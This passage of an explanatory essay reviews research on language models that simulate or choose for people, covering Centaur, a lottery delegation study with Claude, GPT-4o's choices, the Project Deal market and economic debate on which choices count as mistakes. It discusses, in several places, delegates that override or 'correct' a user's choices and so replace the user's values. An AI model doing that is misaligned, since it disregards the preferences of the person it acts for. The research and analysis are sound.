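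Counting matches pushes the twin towards the person's usual choice. If the man forgot in seven years out of ten, the twin with the most matches would forget every year, making it more biased than he is. Counting matches therefore makes a twin more rational only where the person is usually rational already. It can't explain GPT-4o's predictions about gambles, which favoured the higher expected value far more often than the majority of people did.

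Developers can avoid the problem by scoring the probabilities that a model gives instead of its single best guess. The usual measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did. Lower is better. For the man with the insurance, the average score is:

- a model that gives 70% to comparing prices: −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61
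- a model that gives 99% to comparing prices: −0.7 ln 0.99 − 0.3 ln 0.01 ≈ 1.39

An honest answer of 70% gets the best possible score. A simulation can then draw each choice at random with these probabilities, which restores the right number of lapses among the hundred customers.

Random draws are much less useful to a delegate. A delegate that let the man's policy renew in three years out of ten would be deliberately wasting his money, usually in years when he wouldn't have forgotten. Its match rate would also fall by 12 percentage points. Random draws make more sense when the person wants the variation. Someone who orders pasta on 70% of their visits to a restaurant and fish on the rest may like variety, which a delegate that always orders pasta wouldn't provide.

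### Training on what people chose

The most ambitious remedy is to train a model directly on human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Their model was Centaur, which was a poor basis for digital twins when Peng and colleagues tried it. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. The training rewarded Centaur only for predicting the participants' responses, whether right or wrong.

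On participants it had not seen, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person did (an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44). Llama gave about 56% (0.58), and psychologists' specialised models of each task gave about 57% (0.56). Centaur also beat Llama on kinds of problem that were absent from its training, including logical reasoning. In their later work on post-training, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people better on new tasks as well (by 0.28 standard deviations), so further training doesn't have to make a model less humanlike.

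But predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a game in which one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds swapping halfway through. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right on most turns, because it is given the person's real choices and people don't switch often. If the model plays the game on its own, it never switches, even after the odds swap.

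Centaur had a milder form of this problem. When Namazova and colleagues let it play alone, it adapted weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that was no longer rewarded. An ordinary Llama model adapted better, although its predictions were less accurate. This test compared the models with a simulated learner, not with people. Centaur also made many more errors than people do on a card-sorting test it had not been trained on. So training on human choices can overcorrect, making a simulation less rational than the people it simulates.

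The two teams report different results for a third game, in which players decide how much to explore before settling on an option. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, playing alone, earned and explored about as much as people. Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it didn't explore more when it had more turns left. These findings are compatible, because a player can earn and explore about as much as people overall without adjusting to the number of turns left.

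Other critics doubt that we can learn anything from Centaur about how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that its human-like errors in a planning task don't come from the constraints that produce them in people. A model that reproduces people's errors for different reasons is more likely to fail when the situation changes, so this may matter even to somebody who only wants predictions.

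### Has it learned people, or experiments?

Small models trained on the same data as Centaur evidently use the content of the task, although some researchers suspect that models like Centaur ignore it and just continue the pattern of earlier choices. Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* by training 14 smaller models. When they hid what the participants had seen and what feedback they had received, but left the participants' earlier choices in place, the models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and predicted worse than chance.

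What these models learn doesn't carry over very well to new tasks. On the experiments in the training data, all 14 models beat the best model without this training. On 18 other experiments, only three did. Oh and Gobet say that more participants of the same kind would add little and that the range of experiments matters more. Hu and colleagues found something similar with surveys and other tasks outside the laboratory. Centaur scored 8.5 out of 100, while the same Llama model with ordinary post-training scored 16.6. Centaur was better at preserving disagreement, but the ordinary model was better where most people gave the same answer.

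A delegate built on Centaur would also have learned how participants in general go wrong, rather than how its own user does. If three people in ten fall for a trick question about probabilities, a good general model gives everyone a 30% chance of falling for it, which is right for the group but wrong for a user who never does. Centaur can adapt to one person because it is given their earlier choices in the same experiment. A delegate will rarely have dozens of its user's past choices of exactly the kind it now has to make, so it could make mistakes that a careful user wouldn't.

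### Writing the bias down

Instead of hoping that a model picks up a bias from data, a developer can specify it in an equation. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this for a simulated court that hears evidence from old London criminal trials. One of their equations describes people who change their minds too little:

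new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × correct belief

The correct belief follows from the laws of probability, and χ measures how stubborn the person is. Suppose the court is at first 50% sure that the defendant is guilty, then hears evidence that is nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if they are innocent. The correct belief is now 90%, but a court with χ = 0.5 would be only 70% sure.

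Large models could follow such equations fairly well when given them in the prompt. Small models couldn't, but reinforcement learning reduced their errors by 26.5% on values of χ and similar settings that they had not trained on. These errors are departures from the equation, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether real jurors follow it.

This method makes the bias visible and adjustable, which neither Centaur nor a persona prompt does. A developer can see that χ is 0.5 and decide whether to leave it there. But someone has to choose the equation and estimate χ for each user, and an equation for stubbornness won't reproduce the user's weakness for treats.

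It also requires separating what users want from the mistakes they make, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved can't be done from behaviour alone. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore assumes three kinds of mistake in advance: failing to plan ahead, repeating the last action out of habit, and occasional random lapses. It then estimates preferences and mistakes together. The resulting model predicted new choices better than one that assumed perfect planning, but the choices came from language models playing characters, so it's unknown how well the method works on people. If it does work, a developer could remove a user's mistakes without changing their preferences, but only the kinds of mistake the model includes.

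## What happens when a language model makes choices on a person's behalf?

When a language model makes choices for a user, its mistakes can cost the user money, unlike a digital twin's wrong answers to a survey. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, an AI agent with information about a person matched most of that person's choices, but it would have matched most of them without the information too.

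Ellis and Huang recruited 267 American participants online in early 2026. For each participant, Claude Opus 4.5 chose one lottery from each of 13 new pairs, once based on the person's 13 past choices and once based on their written instructions. Participants saw each lottery's average payment and spent at least a minute on the instructions. When they chose from the new pairs themselves, they didn't know that the researchers would compare their choices with Claude's. A computer then drew one choice to pay out, and three times in four it came from a set of choices Claude had made. Participants earned $12 on average, including a fixed $5, so the stakes were real but small.

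| What Claude had to go on | 2 easy problems | 5 hard problems | 6 Allais-type problems | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices | 99% | 69% | 70% | 74% |
| Written instructions | 95% | 66% | 66% | 71% |
| Nothing about the person | | | | 65% |

When Claude was given a person's past choices, it matched about 9.6 of the person's 13 choices, compared with about 8.5 when it knew nothing about them. Most of the improvement needed very little data. Two past choices from the hard or Allais-type problems were enough for Claude to do as well as it did with the written instructions, but two were not enough if they came from the easy problems, where one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average.

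Ellis and Huang also fitted an expected-utility formula to each person's first 13 choices, with one number for the person's aversion to risk and some allowance for error. The formula matched 75% of the new choices, about the same as Claude, and Claude agreed with the formula 80% of the time. Because each problem had only two options, these three percentages determine how often each of them matched the person:

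| | Share of new choices |
|---|---|
| Claude and the formula both matched the person | 64.5% |
| Only Claude matched | 9.5% |
| Only the formula matched | 10.5% |
| Neither matched | 15.5% |

Claude chose differently from the person in 26% of the choices. In about 60% of these mismatches (15.5 of the 26 percentage points), Claude took the lottery that the expected-utility formula predicted and the person took the other one. In the rest, the person followed the formula and Claude didn't. When Claude departed from the formula, it matched the person slightly less than half the time, so its departures apparently captured little of how people depart from expected utility.

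This pattern could mean that the delegate pulls people towards the rational choice, but random slips by the person would also produce it, because the formula describes what the person usually prefers and slips depart from that. Also, a single choice between lotteries rarely violates expected utility, since a violation usually takes a pair of choices.

### People who reverse their choices

Claude did worst for people whose choices came in such pairs. The Allais-type problems gave each person four chances to show a reversal such as the common ratio effect. Each reversal in a person's first 13 choices lowered the match rate on the new ones by 2.6 percentage points when Claude used past choices, and by 4.1 points when it used instructions. The published estimates imply these match rates:

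| Reversals | Past choices | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Four | 78.1 − 4 × 2.6 = 67.7% | 77.1 − 4 × 4.1 = 60.7% |

For someone with four reversals, the instructions produced a lower match rate than the 65% Claude averaged with no information, though Claude would presumably also do worse than average for these people without information. The number of reversals explains only about 8% of the variation in match rates, so it is a weak guide to how well an agent will match any one person.

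Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more reversals have preferences that are harder to put into words. People who follow expected utility only have to convey how much they value different amounts of money, while those who follow prospect theory also have to explain how they weight probabilities. Few people could explain that weighting, although their choices reflect both how they value money and how they weight probabilities.

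Noise is another possible explanation. A person who tossed a coin for every choice would show each of the four reversals half the time, so they would average two reversals and have a 5/16 (31%) chance of showing three or four. Only 23% of the participants showed that many. On average, no agent would match more than half of the coin-tosser's choices. Careless answers therefore raise the number of reversals and lower the match rate, even if the agent corrects nothing.

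The experiment never repeated a problem exactly, so we don't know how often people would have made the same choice twice. Five of the first 13 problems came from a 2017 experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva on why people choose differently when they face the same problem again. A perfect delegate might therefore have scored well below 100%.

Noise doesn't easily explain why reversals hurt agents that follow written instructions more than agents that learn from a person's choices. Random choices should also mislead an agent that learns from them, while instructions could still describe what the person prefers. Careless people may write careless instructions, but the difference remained after Ellis and Huang controlled for demographics and survey answers.

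Researchers could test whether Claude makes people more rational by counting the reversals in the choices it makes for them. If a person shows two reversals in the new problems and Claude shows none when choosing for them, Claude has made their choices more consistent. The main analysis counts reversals only in people's own choices.

An experiment with artificial choosers gives more direct evidence that language models can miss this kind of preference. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) generated choices from preferences they had specified, then tested whether a model could learn those preferences and make recommendations based on them. The model learned risk aversion reasonably well but systematically failed to learn disappointment aversion.

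Disappointment aversion, a theory that the economist Faruk Gul published in 1991, gives extra weight to outcomes that fall short of what the gamble as a whole is worth to the person. Take a gamble that pays a prize with probability p and otherwise nothing, and someone who values every dollar equally. For them,

value = p × prize ÷ (1 + β(1 − p))

where β measures how much they mind disappointment. With β = 0, this is just the expected value. With β = 1, the four options from the earlier example of the common ratio effect have these values:

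- $3,000 for sure: 3,000
- 80% chance of $4,000: 3,200 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 2,667
- 25% chance of $3,000: 750 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 429
- 20% chance of $4,000: 800 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 444

Suppose a person chooses a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but chooses a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. This pair of choices violates expected utility theory. If a model choosing for this person can only learn how risk-averse they are, it would infer from the first choice that they dislike risk. It would then choose the 25% chance of $3,000 for them, although they prefer the 20% chance of $4,000.

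We don't know whether Claude Opus 4.5 did this to the people in Ellis and Huang's experiment. Ellis and Huang got similar results from the expected-utility formula and from one based on prospect theory, which allows for such reversals. Thirteen choices may be too few to show how a person weights probabilities.

### Putting a person into words

Ellis and Huang also had Claude write the instructions. They gave Claude a person's first 13 choices and the same directions the person had received, and Claude described the person's preferences for another agent to follow. Agents given these descriptions matched 73% of the new choices, compared with 71% for agents given people's own instructions. Claude's descriptions were more than six times as long as people's instructions. They used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did, while people used "highest" and "chance" five times as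 often as Claude.

This is partly a difference in vocabulary. The screen labelled a lottery's expected value "Average Payment", so people who cared about it had no reason to write "expected value". Claude's use of the term also doesn't imply that it described people as maximisers. For example, "She often gives up expected value for certainty" uses the term to describe someone who doesn't maximise.

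But describing somebody in terms of expected value can change what a delegate does for them. Imagine a man who goes for the bigger prize whenever he is more likely than not to win it:

| | Sure amount | Gamble | Gamble's expected value | He takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice | $10 | 60% chance of $20 | $12 | the gamble |
| Past choice | $8 | 20% chance of $30 | $6 | the sure amount |
| New choice | $12 | 40% chance of $50 | $20 | the sure amount |

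The description "He takes the option with the higher expected value" fits both of the person's past choices. A language model that used this description to choose for him would take the gamble in the third row, which he would turn down. Nobody could have told from his past choices that the description was wrong.

In the experiment, Claude's descriptions predicted people's choices at least as well as people's own words did, so on average the translation can't have done much harm. But the descriptions might have gained from their length and detail while losing something in translation, and the average match rate doesn't separate these two effects. Comparing the descriptions with people's own words for those who made three or four reversals would be more informative, since expected value describes their choices worst.

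A person's instructions can also conflict with their past choices. Someone may write that they are cautious but have a record of gambling. When Ellis and Huang gave agents both instructions and past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to differences in the companies' post-training, but they did not test that. Two users with the same habits and instructions could therefore get different choices because they use different assistants.

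### Knowing what to expect from an agent

People in the lottery experiment also had to decide whether an agent should use their past choices or their instructions. Among those for whom one agent did better than the other, only 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly different from guessing. Of all participants, 82% picked an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

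The 56% slightly understates how well people chose, because an agent counted as "better" with just one extra match in 13, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Still, they would have done better by always picking the agent based on past choices, which would have been right in 62% of the cases where the two agents differed. That agent had the higher match rate for 46% of people, and the agent based on instructions had it for 28%.

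He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, studied such expectations. They had 300 Americans make nine economic choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user in the same problems, with a small bonus for accurate predictions. The prompt described GPT-4o as "a powerful decision-making agent" acting for a busy user, but included no information about that user. The table shows average choices in seven of the problems, most of them measured in tokens worth a tenth of a cent each.

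| Problem | People chose | People expected GPT-4o to choose | GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens (35% chance to triple the bet) | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Bet from 200 tokens (50% chance of 2.5 times the bet) | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days worth taking over 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Gift to a stranger from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
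| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess in the two-thirds game | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems, people's average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In the first bet, they expected GPT-4o to bet more than they had, but it bet only about a third as much as they did. People also expected GPT-4o to resemble them personally. In most of the problems, someone who chose 10 tokens more than average predicted 3 to 5 tokens more for GPT-4o than other people did. People with more AI experience did not predict better.

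GPT-4o was more patient than people, and its guess in the two-thirds game was closer to the Nash equilibrium. But it wasn't more rational in every task. The first bet has an average return of 5% and the second 25%, so someone who maximises expected value would bet everything in both. GPT-4o bet less than people did in the first and more in the second.

GPT-4o's choices were also hard to reconcile. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 10 tokens and gives the other player 20, whatever the other player does, which is the same rate as in the gift that doubles on the way. Yet GPT-4o gave away 64% of the user's tokens in the gift problem and cooperated only 10% of the time in the game. People were inconsistent in the opposite way. A user who relied on GPT-4o for both choices would have been surprisingly generous with the gift and selfish in the game.

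He and colleagues use a simple theory to show how such misperceptions can hurt users. The user's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the one that would suit them best. Suppose that someone who decides without looking into the details loses 36 on average, and that the details would take too long to check. If they delegated to an AI system that misses the best action by 13, they would lose 169, so they shouldn't delegate. They believe it misses by only half as much, which would mean a loss of 6.5² ≈ 42, so they correctly decide for themselves. Then the developer releases an improved version that misses by 11. They now expect a loss of 5.5² ≈ 30, so they delegate and lose 121, which leaves them worse off than before the improvement.

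By the same reasoning, people with very unusual preferences can see that the system won't suit them and don't delegate to it, so they can end up better off than people with moderately unusual preferences.

### What people want to hand over

People say they want to delegate a fair amount to AI, but seldom everything. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks and said how much of each they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

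| Area | None of the task | The entire task |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 16.0% | 15.0% |

These people are probably more willing to delegate than the general public, since 62% of them had a positive view of AI, but they still trusted AI agents less than human workers or teams of people and AI. They were about equally divided between wanting to delegate everything and wanting to delegate nothing when it came to money, where an unrequested correction is easiest to measure.

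Wheeler and colleagues conclude from a survey that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they keep some control. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say. The question was about how the AI should perform the task, so many people who wanted a veto may not have thought to mention it. The researchers didn't ask respondents whether an agent should choose as the person would or choose what is best for them.

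Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, came closer to asking this. They used a questionnaire about values to build three AI advisers for each of 121 people. On each everyday dilemma, one adviser recommended the decision the person's values favoured, for reasons the person shared. A second recommended the same decision for other reasons, and a third used the person's values to argue for the opposite decision.

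When choosing whom to ask for advice, people picked the third adviser most often, 40% of the time. When they imagined using the advisers for new tasks, they shifted towards the one that agreed with them on both counts, although no adviser was a consistent favourite. They also became more reluctant to use any adviser as its role grew. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about consultation and in 38% of choices about letting an adviser act on their behalf. So people who welcome a challenge from an adviser may still not want a delegate to act on that challenge. The tasks were hypothetical, and a short questionnaire about values only imperfectly predicts what somebody would decide about, say, a promotion.

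### Same goal, different instructions

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, found that people with the same goal got very different results when language models bargained for them. The results should have been similar if the models had mainly replaced people's judgement with their own. Participants wrote instructions for agents that negotiated over a used Toyota Camry, both as buyer and as seller. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 to divide between them. Each participant's bonus depended on how much of this their agents got, and participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations before submitting them.

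The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who bargained with each other directly. Imas and colleagues could explain about 17% of the variation with the characteristics they had measured, such as personality and demographics, and 63% with the text of the instructions. The agents didn't know these characteristics, so the characteristics could affect the results only through what people wrote. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk Imas gave on the work, reports that men's and women's results differed in both kinds of bargaining, but in opposite directions.

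Everyone had the same goal, so these differences don't reflect different wishes. Some people were better at getting an agent to pursue the goal, a skill that *Agentic Interactions* calls "machine fluency". The lottery experiment also suggests this, since instructions worked worse for people with more reversals. In the car negotiations, an agent that overrode its user's poor strategy would have made the user richer, but the agents apparently followed many poor strategies. Delegation therefore doesn't automatically correct people's mistakes, even where correction would be welcome.

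This seems to contradict the finding that digital twins are too similar to each other. But twins rely on the underlying model when a person's survey answers don't help, whereas the bargaining agents had a strategy to follow. How much a delegate corrects its user may therefore depend on how much the user has told it about the task.

### A market with real goods

There is very little evidence from outside the laboratory about language models that make choices for people. The closest thing to a field test is Project Deal, a week-long market in which Claude traded for 69 of Anthropic's employees. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the real goods. The agents didn't check with anyone before agreeing to a price. But the participants were volunteers from the company that makes Claude, and they never traded for themselves under the same conditions.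 We therefore can't tell how often Claude's choices matched the ones they would have made, or whether it traded more sensibly than they would have.

The project compared stronger and weaker delegates. Besides the real market, Anthropic ran three simulated ones, and in two of these it gave about half of the people a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got about $2.70 more as a seller and paid about $2.50 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People hardly noticed the difference and rated the deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

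Instructions about how to bargain made no significant difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. The opposite happened with the used cars, where instructions mattered a great deal and, according to Bronevetsky, changing the model did not. The car buyers and sellers wrote and tested whole strategies, while Anthropic's employees were interviewed for less than ten minutes. With only 69 people, the project could also have missed a moderate effect.

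One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Claude's choice matched his taste very accurately, but he had no use for a second one. Past choices worked well as a guide in the lottery experiment partly because participants could always use more money, whereas having already chosen a snowboard is a good reason not to choose the same one again.

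## Which of the corrected choices were mistakes?

The employee who ended up with two identical snowboards got what his past choices predicted, but not something he could use. A delegate can also fail its user by correcting a choice that wasn't a mistake by the user's own standards. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to tell. They look at whether people change the choice after thinking about it, whether anyone could defend it as rational, or whether the person made it without knowing or noticing something important. The answers often differ, as these three cases show:

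- A woman stays on a green electricity plan only because she started on it. If she had started on the cheaper plan, she would have stayed on that.
- Someone who has $100 to divide offers a man $10 and wants to keep the other $90. The man refuses, so neither of them gets anything.
- A woman chooses between Gambles 1 and 2 below, then between Gambles 3 and 4. She takes Gamble 1 and Gamble 4.

The gambles are a version of Allais's problem that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954 as a lottery with 100 tickets.

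| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose as she does. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble she takes from a pair, and on the other 11 tickets the two pairs are identical. According to Savage's sure-thing principle, an outcome she would get either way shouldn't affect her choice, so she should take Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4. Expected utility theory also requires one of these combinations, but as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, it doesn't determine which.

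### Do people take the choice back?

Savage himself violated the sure-thing principle when Allais gave him questions like these at a conference in Paris in 1952. He later worked through the tickets, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais saw no error, because he thought a careful person could reasonably put a high value on certainty, which only Gamble 1 offers.

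In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested which of the two arguments ordinary people would accept. They gave 29 people a pair of hypothetical choices like Savage's. People who violated the principle then read an argument for following it, people who followed it read an argument for Allais's view, and everybody chose again. This time, 17 of the 29 made the Allais choices. In a second experiment, 39 other people rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but then mostly chose as Savage recommended. So in these two small experiments, what people chose on reflection depended on how the researchers had them reflect.

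The results in Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) seem much more favorable to Savage. They first showed 110 people, mostly students, abstract rules for choosing between lotteries. Six were standard axioms of rational choice and six were the same axioms reversed, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". For each rule, participants decided whether to have it applied to a choice for real money or to make that choice themselves. Participants accepted the standard axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

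Next, everyone made 33 choices between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations of the axioms. Accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. When someone had broken an axiom they had accepted, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the axiom and their choices side by side. The person could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything as it was.

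| Rule that people accepted and broke | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Reversed independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

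People resolved about 60% of the conflicts between their choices and the six axioms, and in nearly four-fifths of those cases they changed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices in those cases as ones that people themselves regarded as mistakes.

The results for individual axioms are less clear. Under branch independence, the rule behind Savage's tickets, replacing one shared outcome with another shouldn't change the choice. Just over half of the violations of this rule led people to change their choices, but there were only 22 violations. Independence is the rule behind the common ratio effect, which involved the choice between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. Only about a third of its violations led people to change their choices.

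The reversed rules suggest that some of these changes may not have corrected mistakes. In an online version with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit reversed independence exactly as often as they did to fit the real axiom. Nobody has a good reason to follow the reversed rule, so some people were probably deferring to a rule they had ticked earlier. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no more likely to change their choices than to drop the real axiom (27% compared with 30%). Among people who did badly, 36% changed their choices and 17% dropped the axiom. If people violated independence simply because they failed to think, we would expect the more reflective people to be the most likely to change their choices.

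### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Payment doesn't explain the difference in results. Slovic and Tversky's participants answered hypothetical questions, while Nielsen and Rehbeck paid theirs according to their choices. But when 147 people took a version of Slovic and Tversky's test for real money, the arguments again failed to reduce violations overall.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) also distinguishes between asking people to endorse axioms in the abstract, before they see how their own choices conflict with them, and confronting people directly with arguments about choices they have made. An abstract rule can sound obviously right to someone who hasn't yet noticed that following it would mean giving up a guaranteed $500,000.

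The results for the sure-thing principle and branch independence are also closer than they look. In the paid test with 147 people, 60 initially violated the sure-thing principle, and 32 of them (53%) changed their choices to fit it after reading the argument for it, compared with 55% for branch independence. But 33 of the 87 people who had followed the principle at first abandoned it after reading Allais's side, so the number of violators only went from 60 to 61.

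Nielsen and Rehbeck could not have observed this second group, because people who accepted an axiom and followed it had no conflict to resolve, and nobody in their experiment read a defence of the Allais choices. Their method can detect regret about breaking a rule but not about following one. Together, the experiments suggest that roughly half of the people who make the Allais choices would reverse them when shown the case against them, and that many others would start making them if they heard the case in favour.

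The electricity customer would probably want to be more consistent. Another of the six axioms was that someone who chooses A over B should always do so. People changed their choices after 79% of violations of this rule and never dropped it. But she could become consistent by always taking the green plan or by always taking the cheap one, so wanting to be consistent isn't enough to determine which plan she should choose.

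Time seems to matter in the case of the refused offer. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel reported in 2011 that people turned down far fewer low offers if they had to wait about ten minutes before answering. Perhaps their anger passed and they thought better of refusing. But resentment at unfair treatment can fade even when it was justified, and it isn't obvious why the calmer answer should count as the person's real one.

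### Can anyone defend it as rational?

People also stand by choices that are mistakes under nearly every theory. One axiom in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment concerned dominance. A lottery dominates another if, for any amount of money, it gives a better chance of winning more than that amount. It's hard to think of a reason to take the worse lottery, and 90% of participants accepted the rule of taking the better one. Yet people changed their choices after only 29% of violations. Some may have found the comparison confusing, and others may have been tired. In a version of the experiment that gave people more conflicts to resolve, the share they left unresolved rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last.

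People can stand by a bad choice, so some philosophers judge a choice by the reasons for it instead of by whether people keep it. Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that the Allais choices can be rational. Expected utility theory is based on values and probabilities, and Buchak adds how much weight the person gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Someone who made the same bet thousands of times would end up close to the average, but someone who makes a large bet once gets a single outcome, and Buchak sees no reason why they must choose as if they would get the average.

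For a gamble with three outcomes, ordered from worst to best, the formula is

value = u(worst) + r(chance of at least the middle outcome) × [u(middle) − u(worst)] + r(chance of the best outcome) × [u(best) − u(middle)]

where u is the person's utility and r turns a probability into a weight between 0 and 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that a 50% chance of doing better gets a weight of only 25%. This isn't a misjudgement of the odds. The person knows that the chance is 50% but cares more about how things turn out if they go badly.

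Suppose the woman with the lottery tickets has this r and values money by its square root. If $500,000 is worth 1 to her, then $2,500,000 is worth √5 ≈ 2.236. The four gambles have these values:

- Gamble 1: 1
- Gamble 2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1.236 ≈ 0.992
- Gamble 3: 0.11² × 1 ≈ 0.012
- Gamble 4: 0.10² × 2.236 ≈ 0.022

One fixed attitude to risk explains why she takes both Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. If r(p) = p instead, Gamble 2 would be worth about 1.11 to her, and she would give up the certain $500,000 to take it.

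Buchak's critics reply that such a person can't stick to her plans. Suppose the woman prefers Gamble 1 but can still switch after learning whether her ticket is among the first 11. If it isn't, she gets $500,000 either way. If it is, she chooses between a certain $500,000, worth 1, and a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000, worth (10/11)² × 2.236 ≈ 1.85, so she would switch to Gamble 2. Waiting for the news therefore amounts to taking Gamble 2, which she currently likes less than Gamble 1, and she would pay up to about $7,500 to give up her right to switch. Somebody who maximises expected utility would never pay to give up the chance to choose with more information.

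Buchak accepts that people with this attitude to risk will sometimes prefer not to learn something, but denies that this makes them irrational. That seems a fair answer for a choice as large as this one. It is less convincing for small choices that someone makes hundreds of times, because good and bad luck then mostly cancel out. Even if the critics are right, they have shown only that the woman's choices are inconsistent, not that she should give up Gamble 1. When Savage corrected himself, he gave up Gamble 4 instead.

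The refusal is easier to defend, because no theory of rational choice requires people to care only about their own money. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 theory, people dislike getting less than others. Suppose the man subtracts 50 cents for every dollar the other person gets above his own share. Accepting $10 while the other keeps $90 is worth 10 − 0.5 × 80 = −30 to him, so he prefers to refuse. He would accept any offer above $25. His choices are consistent, and a delegate that took the $10 for him would be replacing his values without correcting any error in his reasoning.

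The electricity customer has the weakest defence. She might reasonably stay on the green plan if switching took a lot of effort, or if she thought that someone knowledgeable had picked the plan for her. In the experiment, though, switching took no effort, and the researchers assigned the plans at random. She could still reply that she likes to keep whatever she has. But if an invented preference is enough to justify a choice, no choice is ever a mistake. Her choices alone also can't show whether she has that preference.

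### Did the person know and notice?

In papers from 2007 and 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid arguments about which preferences are reasonable. They describe every choice by its options and its "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect what someone chooses but that an adviser has reason to ignore. For the electricity customer, the options are the two plans, and the ancillary condition is which plan she started on.

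Their method has two steps. The adviser first respects any preference that stays the same when the ancillary conditions change. If she took the green plan whichever plan she started on, the adviser would conclude that she prefers it. If her choice depends on the starting plan, the adviser has, in their words, "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". In the second step, the adviser discards "suspect" choices, which people make when something impairs their ability to pay attention, process information or do what they intend. If the remaining choices all agree, the adviser follows them.

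If the customer stayed on the green plan because she overlooked the message that she could switch, that choice is suspect. But she would have overlooked the same message if she had started on the cheaper plan, so the adviser has to discard that choice too and has no choice left to rely on. It would help to know which plan she picks when neither is preselected and she has to choose. If she picks the cheaper plan, staying on the green one was probably a mistake. If she picks the green one, it wasn't, and a delegate that switched her would have made things worse.

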